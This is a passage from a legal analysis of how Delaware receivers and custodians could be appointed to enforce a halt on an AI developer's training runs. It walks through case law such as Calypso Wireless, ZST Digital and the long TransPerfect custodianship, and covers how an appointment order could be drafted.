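A developer could still become insolvent. In *Pope* and *Production Resources v. NCT*, which Montgomery-Reeves also discusses, the warning signs included unpaid court judgments, repeated defaults and lenders who would no longer lend. In *Production Resources*, the auditors also doubted that the company could stay in business. An AI developer might reach this point if investors lost interest just as large payments for chips or data centers came due.

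An insolvent company's suppliers might cut off its compute, which would stop the training without a receiver. If they did not, a receiver might stop it to save cash. But a receiver might also decide to finish a model that was nearly complete, because creditors would recover more from the sale of a finished model. A halt could also end if the company's finances improved. Under the Delaware Code, if the receiver is liquidating the company and the cause for doing so disappears, the court may return the remaining property to the company. The company could also take its case to federal bankruptcy court.

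### A company that disobeys a court order

If a corporation refuses, fails or neglects to obey an order of any Delaware court by the court's deadline, that is "a sufficient ground" for appointing a receiver, according to FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 322*. The applicant need not prove that the company is insolvent or, because neglect is enough, that it meant to defy the court.

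Section 322 has geographical limits. If a company is incorporated outside Delaware, the receiver can take only its assets inside the state, which might amount to very little at Microsoft or SpaceX. The order the company disobeyed must also come from a "court of this State", which seems to exclude federal courts and the courts of other states. If California won an injunction against OpenAI, a breach would probably not justify appointing a receiver under section 322 unless a Delaware court had first adopted the injunction as its own order.

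Calypso Wireless shows how the section works. The company owned a patent on switching phones between cell towers and Wi-Fi, had never earned any revenue, and had not held an annual meeting since 2002. On November 5, 2008, the court ordered it to hold one within 45 days. It never did. Its lawyers said federal securities law required audited accounts first, which it did not have. The company never asked federal regulators for a waiver, though it could have.

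In *Williams v. Calypso Wireless, Inc*, Laster (2012) found the company in breach more than three years after the deadline. He wrote that a receiver in such a case would naturally hold the missed meeting and seat the new board. But Calypso had less than $5,000 in cash and no credible plan to find more, so even a receiver could not realistically have held the meeting. Laster was also troubled that insiders were selling shares to people with almost no reliable information about the company.

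Laster therefore appointed a receiver to dissolve Calypso, sell the patent, pay the company's debts and give stockholders whatever remained. The receiver's first task was to decide, in consultation with federal officials, whether to stop public trading in the stock. Laster acknowledged that dissolution would be drastic for a typical business, but Calypso had no operating business and no employees except its chief executive and a part-time finance chief.

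*Calypso* establishes that a section 322 receiver can have all the powers of a section 291 receiver, even if the company is solvent. It is a weaker guide to what a judge would do at a working AI developer, because the receiver there could carry out the original order by stopping the training, so the judge would have no similar reason to close the company.

### A receiver with one task

*Jagodzinski v. Silicon Valley Innovation Company, LLC* (Parsons, 2012) shows how narrow an appointment can be. Christian Jagodzinski, an investor, had won an order in August 2011 to see the company's books and records. The company did not produce them all, and the court repeated the order in October and November. The company made its only employee available for questioning but still held back documents. It also lost its Delaware lawyer and did not hire another.

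The company was a limited liability company, not a corporation, so instead of section 322 Parsons relied on the court's power to punish contempt and its inherent power to appoint receivers. This matters for a halt because a developer may keep its computing operation in affiliates that are also limited liability companies.

Jagodzinski wanted a receiver with broad control over the company, including the power to sue on its behalf. Parsons refused because this went further than the contempt required. The receiver could only collect and produce the missing documents and do whatever was reasonably related to that, and the role would end when this was done. The company might not have been able to pay an outsider, so Parsons chose Bram Portnoy, who worked for Jagodzinski.

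Many of the company's documents had apparently been destroyed before Portnoy took over, according to a later opinion of the Delaware Court of Chancery. No court order could restore them, so he had to reconstruct them with help from the company's bankers, lawyers and others.

In January 2013, Parsons appointed Portnoy as the company's receiver, and by 2015 Portnoy was winding it down. Jagodzinski, who had first asked for the receivership, now wanted to end it. *Court Calls Foul on Attempt to Bench Receiver* (Sherry, 2015) reports that Parsons kept Portnoy in place because he was not convinced that Jagodzinski was acting for the company's benefit rather than out of hostility to Portnoy. A petitioner who obtains a receiver to enforce a halt should likewise expect to be unable to direct the receiver or simply call the receiver off, because the receiver answers to the judge.

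### A receiver over a larger business

Calypso had almost no business, and the company in *Jagodzinski* had one employee. ZST Digital Networks was much larger and had reported more than $100 million in assets in 2011. It was a Delaware parent company that sold network equipment to cable operators in China through a chain of subsidiaries.

Peter Deutsch, a stockholder in ZST Digital Networks, won the right to inspect the company's records after it failed to defend his lawsuit. The company then ignored the judgment. In *Deutsch v. ZST Digital Networks, Inc*, Laster (2018) recounts how he appointed a receiver under section 322 in March 2013 with full authority over the company's property anywhere in the world. The order required directors, officers and employees to cooperate.

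The receiver replaced the directors of the subsidiaries in the British Virgin Islands and Hong Kong, and a British Virgin Islands court rejected a challenge from the chief executive, Bo Zhong. But Zhong kept practical control of the operating company in China. He and his managers refused to let a potential buyer see the facility, and when the receiver tried to remove him as a director, Zhong moved about $3 million in property to a company his son controlled. A Chinese court dismissed the receiver's lawsuit on technical grounds.

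Five years after the appointment, the company still had not complied. Laster ruled that he could hold Zhong and his son in contempt even though Deutsch had sued only the company. He issued a new order giving them 60 days to comply before he would consider arrest warrants.

A receiver at an American developer would have an easier time than the receiver in *ZST* did, since American courts could reach most of the managers and many of the data centers. But *ZST* is still the best evidence of what section 322 can do at a working business. The receiver there had every legal power he needed but could not get into the building, and his fees and expenses came to about $2 million in the first seven months.

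### From a stop order to a receiver

To use section 322 for a halt, a petitioner would first have to get an order to stop training by a certain date. If the company missed the date, the petitioner would have to prove that it had and apply for a receiver.

The first step, getting the stop order, is the hardest because section 322 gives no one a right to it, so the petitioner needs some other legal claim. Stockholders with enough shares in a public benefit corporation could sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit. A business partner could sue over a contractual promise to pause, and Delaware's attorney general might try to enforce the terms of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. Any of these claims could fail. Directors have wide freedom to take risks in good faith, and no known ruling treats a decision to train a model as a breach of duty.

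The company could also consent to a court order to pause. If it promises to pause when settling a lawsuit, and a judge agrees to enter that promise as an order, breaking it would be disobedience under section 322. This may be the most practical way for a developer to bind itself, though it requires a genuine lawsuit and a judge willing to supervise compliance.

Section 322 applies when a company fails to obey a court order "within the time fixed by the court". If an order simply forbids training, the company could argue that the order fixed no time and that a later restart therefore falls outside the section. The judge could avoid this argument by setting a date for the shutdown and regular dates afterward on which the company must file sworn reports that training is still off.

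Those reports would also make a breach easier to prove. The disobedience in *Calypso*, *Jagodzinski* and *ZST* was obvious without an investigation, since the meeting never happened or the documents never came. A secret training run would be less obvious. But if the order required the company to hand over job records every week and admit an inspector, withholding a record or refusing the inspector entry would itself be a breach. The petitioner could then apply for a receiver without first proving that any training had taken place.

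If the company filed false reports, the petitioner would still need evidence from employees or from outsiders such as cloud providers, much as Portnoy had to go outside the company for its records. The order could require the company to preserve its logs, but a company willing to train in secret might also delete them.

At the third step, the judge could still refuse, because a breach is a sufficient ground for appointing a receiver but does not appear to require it. The company could cancel the run as soon as the petitioner applied and argue that there was nothing left to fix. It might also blame an engineer's mistake, or propose a fine or a monitor instead of a receiver. Parsons called a receiver an "extraordinary remedy" and appointed one only after the company had failed to comply with three orders.

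A judge might more readily accept a request modeled on the narrow appointment in Jagodzinski's case. The petitioner could ask for a receiver who controls only the company's compute, and only as far as necessary to prevent the forbidden training. The directors would still run everything else. If the company resisted, the petitioner could return and ask for more, as Parsons expressly allowed Jagodzinski to do.

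Section 322 has been faster than section 291 in the few examples available. The receiver was appointed about nine weeks after the motion for contempt in *ZST* and about 12 weeks after it in *Jagodzinski*. In *Calypso*, Laster ruled four weeks after the motion, although he had already expedited a related dispute. To stop a run from finishing during those weeks, the petitioner could ask the judge to name the receiver in the stop order itself, with the appointment to take effect on proof of a breach. No known Delaware decision approves this for a halt, and the company would probably object that it had not yet disobeyed an order.

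### Fraud and gross mismanagement

Bighorn also tried to use the court's older, non-statutory power to appoint a receiver. In addition to the grounds Will mentioned (mismanagement, misconduct and breach of trust), the Delaware Supreme Court's *Hall v. John S. Isaacs & Sons Farms, Inc.* (1960) allows a receiver for a solvent company that faces an imminent danger of great loss that nothing else can prevent.

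*Hall* concerned four family companies in Delaware that owned about 8,000 acres of farmland, raised about a million chickens a year and ran a cold storage plant. Dorothy Hall and her husband accused her brothers of overpaying themselves, refusing to pay dividends and misusing the proceeds of her bonds. The couple asked for receivers to liquidate all four companies.

The court refused because the companies were profitable and well run. Some of the accusations needed a further hearing, but the court did not think failure to pay dividends justified liquidation. It contrasted the case with *Tansey v. Oil Producing Royalties*, in which the officer in charge had used company assets for his own benefit and planned to abandon the business.

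Judges have since used the power when they expected misconduct to continue. In *Jagodzinski*, Parsons cited *Carlson v. Hallinan*, a 2006 case in which the court found a receiver appropriate because the people in charge had repeatedly breached their duties and would otherwise have kept doing so. In *Calypso*, Laster cited the court's power to deal with fraudulent and illegal conduct by Delaware companies.

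The Delaware Supreme Court cited *Hall* again in 2017, in the TransPerfect case. The court noted that lawmakers had revised the corporation law in 1967 to ease the heavy burden of proof that earlier cases had imposed. But that change helps petitioners whose company is deadlocked, not those who rely on the general power.

A united board that studies the risks of a training run and approves it has probably not committed misconduct of this kind, even if outside experts think the decision is reckless. The petitioner would have a much stronger case if executives had told the board that the run was over and secretly continued it, or if the company had raised money by citing a pause that it never observed. The case would also be stronger if the training violated a criminal law.

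The danger of great loss is a more direct argument, since a catastrophe could ruin the developer that caused it. But the loss must be imminent, so the petitioner would again need evidence about a particular run. A judge might also think an injunction is enough. If the company then disobeyed the injunction, the petitioner could use section 322 and would no longer have to meet the test in *Hall*.

### The routes compared

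The table includes the custodian route for comparison. The last column assumes the developer is a solvent Delaware company whose directors all want to keep training.

| Route | Who applies | What the applicant must prove | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custodian under section 226(a) | A stockholder | A failed election of directors, a harmful board deadlock or an abandoned business | Rarely; only a failed election could apply |
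| Receiver under section 291 | A creditor or stockholder | Insolvency, by clear and convincing evidence, and a benefit that outweighs the harm | No |
| Receiver under section 322 | The statute names no one; in *Calypso* and *ZST*, the person who had won the order | That the corporation missed a deadline in a Delaware court's order | Yes, once there is a stop order |
| Receiver for contempt at a limited liability company | In *Jagodzinski*, the person who had won the order | That the company knowingly disobeyed and that a receiver is needed to correct it | Yes, if the stop order binds that company |
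| Receiver under the court's general power | In *Hall*, stockholders | Gross mismanagement, misconduct, breach of trust or an imminent great loss to the company | Only with strong evidence of fraud, similar misconduct or imminent ruin |

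## TransPerfect: what happened under a custodian from 2015 to 2021, and after

TransPerfect Global was solvent and profitable when the Court of Chancery put an outsider on its board. It sold translation, website localization and support for lawsuits through 92 offices, and had more than 3,500 full-time employees. Its custodian, Robert Pincus, served from August 2015 to April 2021. Philip Shawe, one of the company's founders, fought him for much of that time.

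The case is good evidence of how long a Delaware court will support a custodian at a large operating business. But Pincus's main job was to sell the company, and no one asked him to stop any of its work.

### Two founders who could not agree

Shawe and Elizabeth Elting started the company in 1992 from their dorm room at New York University's business school. They got engaged in 1996, and Elting called off the marriage the next year. They kept running the business as co-chief executives. From 2007 they were also its only directors, although the bylaws provided for three.

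Elting owned 50 of the 100 shares. Shawe owned 49, and his mother, Shirley, owned one, which let the company claim the benefits of being majority-owned by women. The trial court found that Shawe treated his mother's share as his own, so in practice the founders were equal owners.

The Delaware Supreme Court, in *Shawe v. Elting* (2017), described how each founder held up what the other wanted, including acquisitions, hiring, bonuses and payments to stockholders. Shawe intercepted Elting's mail, monitored her phone calls and read her emails, among them thousands of confidential messages with her lawyers. Elting refused to pay the lawyers defending the company in a patent case. The two filed four lawsuits against each other.

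On May 23, 2014, Elting asked the Court of Chancery to appoint a custodian to sell the company. Chancellor Andre Bouchard, then the court's chief judge, held 12 hearings and a six-day trial and decided 16 motions. Both sides agreed that the stockholders could not elect new directors, so Elting had already met one of the legal grounds for appointing a custodian.

Bouchard also found that the director deadlock was injuring the business, even though the company was profitable. Much of the evidence came from the company's senior staff. The chief operating officer had written of a "mass exodus" from the accounting and finance departments, and the head of sales called the feud the company's biggest business issue. Major clients had raised concerns. Acquisitions had generally supplied 16.5% to 20% of annual revenue, but the founders had not agreed on one since 2013.

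A stockholder at a deadlocked AI developer could look for the same kind of evidence, such as resignations by senior researchers or letters from worried customers, but would have to show that the board's division was causing the damage.

Bouchard tried mediation before turning to a sale. In March 2015, soon after the trial, he appointed Pincus, a partner at the law firm Skadden, as mediator. When almost three months of mediation failed, he gave the founders another month. He issued his 104-page decision on August 13, nearly 15 months after Elting's petition.

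### The three remedies Bouchard considered

Bouchard decided against doing nothing and leaving Elting to sell her half of the company to someone else. His reasons were that the feud was already hurting the business and that Shawe's behavior made it doubtful an outsider would pay a fair price to co-own the company with him.

He also rejected appointing a custodian as a permanent third director or giving one some other way to break ties. The founders were fairly young and might stay in their jobs for decades, so the court would be drawn into "essentially perpetual oversight over the internal affairs of the Company". The Delaware Supreme Court later agreed that a constant monitor and tie-breaker would be expensive, cumbersome and very intrusive.

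The remaining option was to sell the company, which would separate the founders and keep the business intact. Bouchard called this an unusual remedy that a court should use only as a last resort.

Bouchard's objection to the second remedy is a serious problem for anyone who wants an open-ended halt. A custodian who had to keep an AI developer from training until further notice might also need the court's help for decades, and the company's lawyers would quote Bouchard to argue against it.

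The petitioner could reply that Bouchard was worried about disputes on every subject that might come before a board, whereas a halt concerns one activity and could have an end date. The petitioner could add that a sale would solve the problem Bouchard faced but would not stop an AI developer from training, because the buyer could continue. A judge might accept all of this and still decide that an activity needing such long supervision is a matter for legislators.

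### The appeal over the custodian's powers

Shawe appealed, and in February 2017 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld both the appointment and the plan for a sale. One justice dissented.

Shawe's main argument was that section 226 does not let a court order the sale of a solvent company over its stockholders' objections. The majority held that he had waived this argument by not raising it before Bouchard. But because the dissenting justice accepted the argument, the majority also gave its reasons for rejecting it.

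The dispute was over how to read the exceptions to a custodian's default duty to continue the business. One applies "when the Court shall otherwise order", and the others cover abandoned businesses and certain close corporations. The majority read these as three separate exceptions, so a judge can replace the default at any company where a custodian is justified. The majority also noted that state law makes Delaware's corporation law part of every Delaware company's charter, so shareholders accept the court's powers when they buy stock.

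The dissenting justice thought the majority had confused the company's property with its owners' property. A liquidation disposes of a company's assets, but this sale would take away the stockholders' shares. When Delaware's legislature allows that, as it does in mergers, it does so expressly, and it did not do so in section 226. The justice added that courts should interfere in companies as little as possible, and that no one had found a case in which a court used section 226 to force a sale on an unwilling stockholder.

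The majority answered that the distinction made no practical difference at TransPerfect. The Delaware corporation was a holding company, so the court could have ordered it to sell its subsidiaries and pass on the cash. Neither founder wanted that, and it would probably have brought in less money.

The dissent's property argument would do little to defeat a halt, since a halt doesn't transfer anyone's shares. Its argument for minimal interference would help the company more, because a custodian who stops training overrules the managers on the central question of their business. A custodian who runs an auction can leave such questions to the managers and the eventual buyer.

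A petitioner would rely on the majority's broad reading of "otherwise order". The company could point out that those words qualify a duty not to liquidate. The Delaware Supreme Court did not consider whether the words let a judge keep a company open while shutting down its main activity. The company could also argue that the majority's reading was unnecessary to the result, because Shawe had already lost by raising the point too late.

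Shirley Shawe also argued that forcing her to sell her share might be an unconstitutional taking of her property. The Delaware Supreme Court left the question open because none of the 11 law firms on the Shawes' side had raised it in the Court of Chancery. Investors in a halted AI developer might make a similar claim about the lost value of their stock, and they would presumably raise it in time.

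### What Pincus controlled

*Transperfect Global, Inc. v. Pincus* (Traynor, 2022) describes the order that appointed Pincus. The order put him in charge of the sale, made him the third director, and required him to break board ties on critical business decisions. He could hire advisers, and the company had to pay him his usual hourly rate as a Skadden partner. He filed regular status reports with the court.

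The founders remained co-chief executives. Nothing in the Delaware Supreme Court's accounts suggests that Pincus managed the staff, ran daily operations or closed any part of the business. The TransPerfect case is therefore no evidence that employees will obey a custodian who tells them to stop work their chief executive wants done.

Pincus's vote on the board mattered only when the two founders disagreed, because he could then side with one to outvote the other. A custodian with one vote on an AI developer's board would lose if all the other directors wanted to continue training. To enforce a halt, the custodian would need power over training that does not depend on the board, like the power Pincus had over the sale.

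Bouchard had refused to create a tie-breaking role as a permanent remedy, but he gave Pincus that role until the sale. Pincus sat on the board from August 2015 until May 2018, nearly three years. A petitioner could use this to argue that a Delaware court will tolerate an outsider's vote for that long if a definite event will end it. For a halt that lasts until an outside evaluator approves a set of safeguards, that event would be the approval, although no one could be sure when or whether it would come.

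### How the sale worked

Pincus designed an auction in which both founders could bid against outsiders, and Bouchard approved the plan in July 2016. Bidders had to offer cash or marketable securities unless a stockholder chose to accept something else.

The final rounds of bidding took place in November 2017. *Transperfect Holdings LLC v. Robert Pincus* (Matey, 2025), a later federal ruling, lists the revised bids of November 15. H.I.G., an investment firm that owned TransPerfect's top competitor, offered $925 million, of which $125 million was a promissory note. The investment firm Blackstone, whose group Elting had joined, offered $740 million, and Shawe's company offered $710 million.

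The next day Pincus told Shawe that others had bid more, and that he would choose Shawe's offer if Shawe raised it. Shawe raised it to $770 million, which meant paying Elting $385 million in cash for her half. Traynor noted that H.I.G.'s offer was still slightly higher, but Pincus judged that Shawe's had fewer conditions, was better on other terms, and would keep virtually all the employees.

Elting opposed the result. Bouchard approved the sale in February 2018, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed his decision on May 3. Pincus left the board four days later but remained custodian to finish a few tasks.

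Pincus sold the company to the founder who had resisted the sale, because he thought that founder's offer was the best. A custodian selling an AI developer might also choose the best offer, whichever founder made it. If the founders had fallen out over safety, an auction could well give the company to the one most eager to train models, because that founder would expect to earn the most from owning it. Asking for a sale is therefore risky for a petitioner who wants a halt.

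### The lawsuit in Nevada

For about a year after the sale closed, the parties were fairly calm. Pincus took his fees from an escrow fund that Shawe and Elting had paid into equally, and neither Shawe nor the company objected.

In May 2019, Pincus told the court that he would bill TransPerfect directly for time spent on two new lawsuits that did not involve Elting. In one, an advisory firm claimed that Shawe had not paid for its help with his bid. In the other, TransPerfect accused H.I.G. of stealing trade secrets during the auction. Pincus asked for $65,203.85 in total. TransPerfect did not object, and Bouchard approved the payments.

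TransPerfect then sued Pincus in a Nevada state court on August 13, claiming that it did not owe the money and that he had breached his duties as a director. By then or shortly afterward, the company had moved its incorporation from Delaware to Nevada. The move did not release it from Bouchard's order approving the sale, which had given the Court of Chancery exclusive jurisdiction over the parties in all matters related to the case.

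Pincus asked Bouchard to hold both TransPerfect and Shawe in contempt, and Bouchard did so about seven weeks later, on October 17. He threatened a fine of $30,000 for each day that the Nevada suit continued and ordered them to pay Pincus's expenses from the dispute. TransPerfect dropped the suit the day before the fine would have started.

On appeal, Traynor upheld the contempt finding against TransPerfect. To hold someone in civil contempt, a judge must find that the person was bound by an order, had clear notice of it and meaningfully violated it. The party seeking contempt must show that this is more likely than not, and the accused must then explain why it was unable to comply. TransPerfect said that at least six lawyers had studied the orders and found nothing improper in suing, but this defense failed because the order plainly covered the suit.

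An AI developer would be unlikely to do better than TransPerfect with a legal memo claiming that a reinforcement learning job is not "training", if the halt order clearly covers reinforcement learning. But the threatened fine would need to be much larger. At $30,000 a day, the fine would total about $11 million a year, which a developer spending billions on compute could treat as a minor expense. TransPerfect also had little to lose by giving in, since it could make the same arguments about fees in Delaware.

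### Why Shawe escaped the contempt finding

Shawe owned 99% of TransPerfect and was its only chief executive, yet the Delaware Supreme Court threw out the contempt finding against him personally. He was not a plaintiff in the Nevada lawsuit, and Bouchard had not found that he told the company to sue. Traynor held that a judge must specifically find that a person was responsible for a company's contempt before holding that person liable, and that owning or running the company is not enough.

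Shawe had barely raised this point in the Court of Chancery, so the Delaware Supreme Court would ordinarily have refused to hear it. It made an exception because Bouchard had treated Shawe differently in a similar dispute. TransPerfect had also sued a law firm in New York, and Bouchard had declined to hold Shawe in contempt over that suit without evidence that he had directed it. Morris James' *Chancery Discharges Custodian in TransPerfect Litigation, Denies Contempt Motion* reports that Bouchard found that the New York suit also violated his orders. He did not hold TransPerfect in contempt either, because it had agreed to pause the suit and had refiled its claims in Delaware.

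When enforcing a halt, this rule would matter most if the company secretly restarted training. Proof that its chips were training a forbidden model could support holding the company in contempt. To punish the chief executive, the petitioner would also need evidence, such as a message or a witness, that the chief executive had ordered the restart or was otherwise responsible for it. Engineers' chat logs and records of who approved each job might provide this evidence.

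### The end of the custodianship

Bouchard asked the parties to mediate the remaining issues, but by November 2020 the talks had stalled. He then asked Pincus to apply for his discharge. Pincus proposed a 17-paragraph order that set out his protections from lawsuits in detail, while Shawe and TransPerfect proposed a single paragraph. On April 14, 2021, Bouchard ended the custodianship with an order that fell between the two. It repeated Pincus's main protections and required TransPerfect to give up any claims against him over his work as custodian.

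TransPerfect argued that the sale agreement had already set the terms of the custodian's release. Traynor rejected this because a contract, even one approved by a judge, cannot limit in advance the court's statutory power over a custodian.

This ruling could help or hurt a halt. A developer could not use a private agreement to force a custodian out early. But if the developer and a stockholder settled a case by agreeing to a five-year custodianship, the judge could presumably end it after two years.

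Bouchard had given Pincus and Skadden judicial immunity and required TransPerfect to pay for their legal defense, and these protections may be essential. The Delaware Supreme Court's 2022 ruling lists further cases brought by Shawe or TransPerfect, with captions that name Elting, Pincus, a law firm and Bouchard as opponents. Few people would agree to shut down an AI developer's training if its owners could then sue them and they had to pay for their own defense.

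### What the custodian cost

Pincus asked for $3,868,363 in fees and expenses for the period from May 2019 to December 2020. In April 2021 Bouchard awarded him $3,242,251, with a 135-page opinion explaining the order. TransPerfect had to pay about $1.9 million of this, and about $186,000 came from the escrow fund. The remaining $1.15 million or so was the contempt sanction for the Nevada suit. The sale had been complete for a year or more when he did this work, so most of the money can't have paid for selling the company.

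Some of TransPerfect's complaints had a basis. In 2019 Bouchard found that the company had violated two fee orders but declined to hold it in contempt for those violations, citing practical concerns about the billing process. He told Pincus to provide more documents in future. A TransPerfect press release quotes his instruction that each petition show the date, task, hourly rate and time spent. In 2021 he cut or refused charges in at least six categories, including clerical work and the monthly letters to the court.

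TransPerfect missed the deadline of May 7, 2021, and finished paying its share in September, after Pincus had filed another motion for contempt. The company had also appealed, and in June 2021 the Court of Chancery put objections to later bills on hold until the appeal was over (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2023). The arguments resumed after the Delaware Supreme Court ruled.

By then, Kathaleen McCormick had succeeded Bouchard as chancellor. In an August 2023 letter in *In re TransPerfect Global, Inc* (McCormick, 2023), she listed TransPerfect's objections, including a claim that Pincus and Skadden had acted in bad faith. Bloomberg Law's *TransPerfect's 'Regurgitated' Skadden Fee Challenge Rejected* (2023) reports that she repeatedly criticized the company for reviving arguments that she and Bouchard had already rejected. That November, the Delaware Court of Chancery noted that the vast majority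 of Pincus's current bills were for lawyers' fees and expenses in the fee litigation or in a separate suit against him.

The dispute was still going in June 2024. McCormick (2024), in *In re TransPerfect Global, Inc*, rejected another round of objections and refused to cap what Pincus could spend on an appeal. She also refused to allow an immediate appeal, saying TransPerfect could appeal when it had "ceased creating fee-generating work for Pincus".

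No known court ruling gives a total for the whole custodianship. The available figures cover different things:

| Amount | What it covers | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $7.1 million | Elting's legal fees, which Shawe had to pay because of his misconduct in the litigation | A court order upheld on appeal |
| $3,242,251 | Pincus's fees and expenses, May 2019 to December 2020 | A court order upheld on appeal |
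| $5.25 million | Fees already awarded to Pincus by the time of a later motion | TransPerfect's motion, as McCormick quoted it |
| Over $50 million | All fees charged by Pincus and his agents | A TransPerfect press release |

The $5.25 million is probably separate from the 2021 award, because TransPerfect was asking for a final judgment on the $5.25 million and the 2021 award already had one. If so, the two total about $8.5 million. The figure of over $50 million comes from a TransPerfect press release that accused Pincus and his lawyers of unethical conduct. It may be accurate, since an auction of this size requires bankers, accountants and lawyers, and the table includes no court figure for the years of the auction. But TransPerfect was disputing these bills when it made the claim.

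A large AI developer could afford even $50 million, but that amount might deter a smaller company's stockholders from asking for a custodian, since the company's money is indirectly theirs. The more useful finding for a halt is that TransPerfect had to keep paying, and each lawsuit it lost against Pincus in effect added to its own costs.

### The buyer's fraud suit

Shawe came to believe he had paid too much. In November 2022, TransPerfect Holdings, the company he had used to buy Elting's half, sued Pincus and Credit Suisse in federal court for securities fraud. According to Bloomberg Law's *TransPerfect Buyer Alleges Fleecing by Lawyer, Credit Suisse* (2022), the company claimed they had added $70 million to the price by falsely citing other offers.

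The suit relied on an email that Holdings had obtained in 2021 during another case. In it, H.I.G.'s adviser reported that Pincus had given no credit for H.I.G.'s promissory note and other conditional payments, and had valued an earlier H.I.G. bid at about $50 million less than Shawe's. Holdings argued that Pincus had therefore misled Shawe by telling him that another bid was substantially higher.

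Hall (2024) dismissed the suit in *Transperfect Holdings, LLC v. Pincus*. In June 2025 the federal appeals court affirmed the dismissal, in an opinion by Matey, because Holdings had not sued within two years of when it could have discovered the facts. When Elting challenged the sale in 2018, Shawe defended it by telling the Delaware Supreme Court that his offer was far superior to H.I.G.'s on important terms and very close on price, so he could not claim to have learned this in 2021.

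The appeals court did not decide whether Pincus had misled anyone. *3rd Circuit Won't Rehear Fraud Claims Against Custodian Financial Adviser* (Mealey's, 2025) reported in July that the court had refused to rehear the case. This is the latest known ruling in the litigation, more than 11 years after Elting's petition and seven years after the sale closed.

McCormick had meanwhile held that TransPerfect must pay Pincus's reasonable costs of defending himself in the federal suit, so Shawe's companies were paying for both sides.

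### A prize for cooperating

Bouchard chose a sale partly to avoid supervising TransPerfect forever, but he and then McCormick kept issuing orders about it for six years after the sale closed. Shawe's persistence never led a court to remove Pincus, and the court's position stayed the same when McCormick replaced Bouchard as chancellor in 2021. The case gives a developer little reason to expect that it could defeat a custodian by filing lawsuits until the judge lost interest.

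But it might have other ways to resist. Shawe got what he wanted by taking part in the auction, and Traynor noted that relations with Pincus improved briefly when Shawe won. Managers who want to train a model would gain nothing similar from cooperating with a halt, unless the court offered them a way to end it sooner.

Shawe's defiance after the sale was also mostly easy to reverse. TransPerfect ended the Nevada suit by filing a notice, but a developer that stops a forbidden training run still has the weights.

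## Writing an appointment order that requires a halt

Appointing a custodian or receiver does not by itself halt training, because neither officer has a duty to stop it unless the judge imposes one in the appointment order. No known order imposes this duty, so a petitioner would have to draft one that does, drawing on the Delaware statutes, the court's procedural rules and orders that judges wrote for other purposes.

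### The limits on a custodian's powers

By default, section 226(b) gives a custodian a receiver's powers and a duty to continue the business. *Giuricich v. Emtrol Corp* (Herrmann, 1982) treated those powers as the maximum a judge may grant. The judge chooses which to grant and for how long, and should limit the custodian's involvement in the company's affairs to the minimum that fairness and justice require.

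Emtrol made air pollution equipment. Its technical founders owned half the stock. Continental Boilerworks, which had supplied the money, controlled the other half and five of the seven board seats. The two sides could not agree on new directors, so Continental's majority would have stayed in office indefinitely. Herrmann ordered the lower court to appoint a custodian with sharply limited powers.

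That custodian had a wider role than the tie-breaker Stuhlmiller describes. The custodian could decide any question properly before the board on which the directors were not unanimous, so one dissenting director was enough to let the custodian decide. The decision then bound the directors and officers as an act of the company.

At an AI developer, the same wording would let one director who opposed a training run hand the decision to the custodian, but it would not stop a board that unanimously supported the run. Herrmann also provided for the custodian to leave if every stockholder asked the court. A petitioner seeking a halt should keep that clause out of the order, since the other owners could buy out the one stockholder who objected and then make the request.

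### Whether a halt continues the business

The wording of section 226(b) helps the petitioner because it contrasts continuing the business with liquidating the company's affairs and distributing its assets. A developer under a halt is not liquidating its affairs or distributing its assets, since it keeps its staff, chips and model weights and still has customers. TransPerfect could not make acquisitions, a regular source of its revenue, because of its deadlock, but the Delaware Supreme Court treated it as a profitable, working business.

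The company could answer that a halt would amount to a slow liquidation. Its existing models would quickly lose value as customers moved to rivals' better ones, its researchers would leave for companies where they could train new models, and its payments on chips and data centers would continue. After a year or two, it might have little left to sell.

A comparison from contract law could help either side. Contracts to buy a company often require someone to keep the business running in its ordinary course. In *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton*, a 2026 case about a video game studio, Will judged this by the practice of the whole company and not by what particular employees did, according to an analysis on Mondaq, a legal news site. A judge who took the same approach to section 226(b) might accept that a developer with large sales of existing models was still in business. But the judge might also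 count training new models as part of that business, since it is part of an AI developer's past practice.

Section 226(b) requires a custodian to continue the business, and the length of a halt would probably matter most in deciding whether it meets that duty. Six months without training looks like a pause in one activity, whereas an indefinite halt looks more like the end of the business. A careful petitioner would ask the judge to find that the halt is consistent with continuing the business and, in case that finding fails on appeal, to "otherwise order", which section 226(b) allows. The TransPerfect ruling left it unclear whether those words cover a halt. Appointing a receiver under section 322 avoids the problem because the duty applies only to custodians.

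### Which property passes to the officer

Under section 292 of the Delaware Code's *Insolvency; Receivers and Trustees*, a receiver takes legal title to the company's property on appointment, without a deed or other transfer document. The section covers property of every kind, wherever it is, except real estate outside Delaware. No known decision applies the section to an AI developer, so the table below is an inference from its wording.

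| Asset | What a receiver would probably get | What a receiver would not get |
|---|---|---|
| Chips the company owns | Title to them, in any location | Chips that a subsidiary owns |
| A leased data center outside Delaware | Perhaps the lease, if a court classes it as personal property and not real estate | The building, which belongs to the landlord |
| Rented cloud capacity | The company's rights under the contract | The provider's machines, or protection from a valid cancellation |
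| Model weights | The company's copies and its legal rights in them | Copies that partners lawfully hold |

Subsidiaries are the largest gap. If a developer's chips belong to a subsidiary limited liability company, the receiver acquires the developer's stake in that company, not the chips. The receiver would then have to use the stake to replace the subsidiary's managers, as the receiver in *ZST* did in the British Virgin Islands and Hong Kong.

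Section 292 also excludes receivers whom the court appoints while a lawsuit is pending. Practical Law lists this kind of receivership among the court's provisional remedies, alongside preliminary injunctions and temporary restraining orders. A petitioner who wanted to stop a run before trial would naturally ask for a temporary receiver, but the receiver would not have title to any of the company's chips, so the order would have to grant possession and control expressly.

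It is unclear whether a custodian gets title to the company's property. Section 292 mentions trustees and receivers, not custodians. A petitioner could point out that section 226(b) gives a custodian the "title" of a receiver, but that word may refer to the name of the office rather than ownership of property. Herrmann called a custodian's receiver powers "standby" powers, which suggests that they stay in reserve until a judge needs them. A custodian also has little need to own the business, since the job is to keep it going.

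A drafter can avoid the question of who holds title by giving the custodian exclusive control of named property and leaving title with the company. This would also reduce the risk of breaching a loan or lease that forbids transfers.

### Replacing the board, joining it or controlling compute

The most intrusive order would suspend the directors and give the officer all their powers. The officer could then stop training, block a sale of the weights and dismiss executives without anyone's agreement. But the officer would also have to set prices, raise money and settle lawsuits, so the job would need an experienced chief executive with good technical advisers. Such an order would be hard to defend as the minimum that Herrmann required. An officer who has to pay for idle data centers would also have the same financial reasons to train as the old board.

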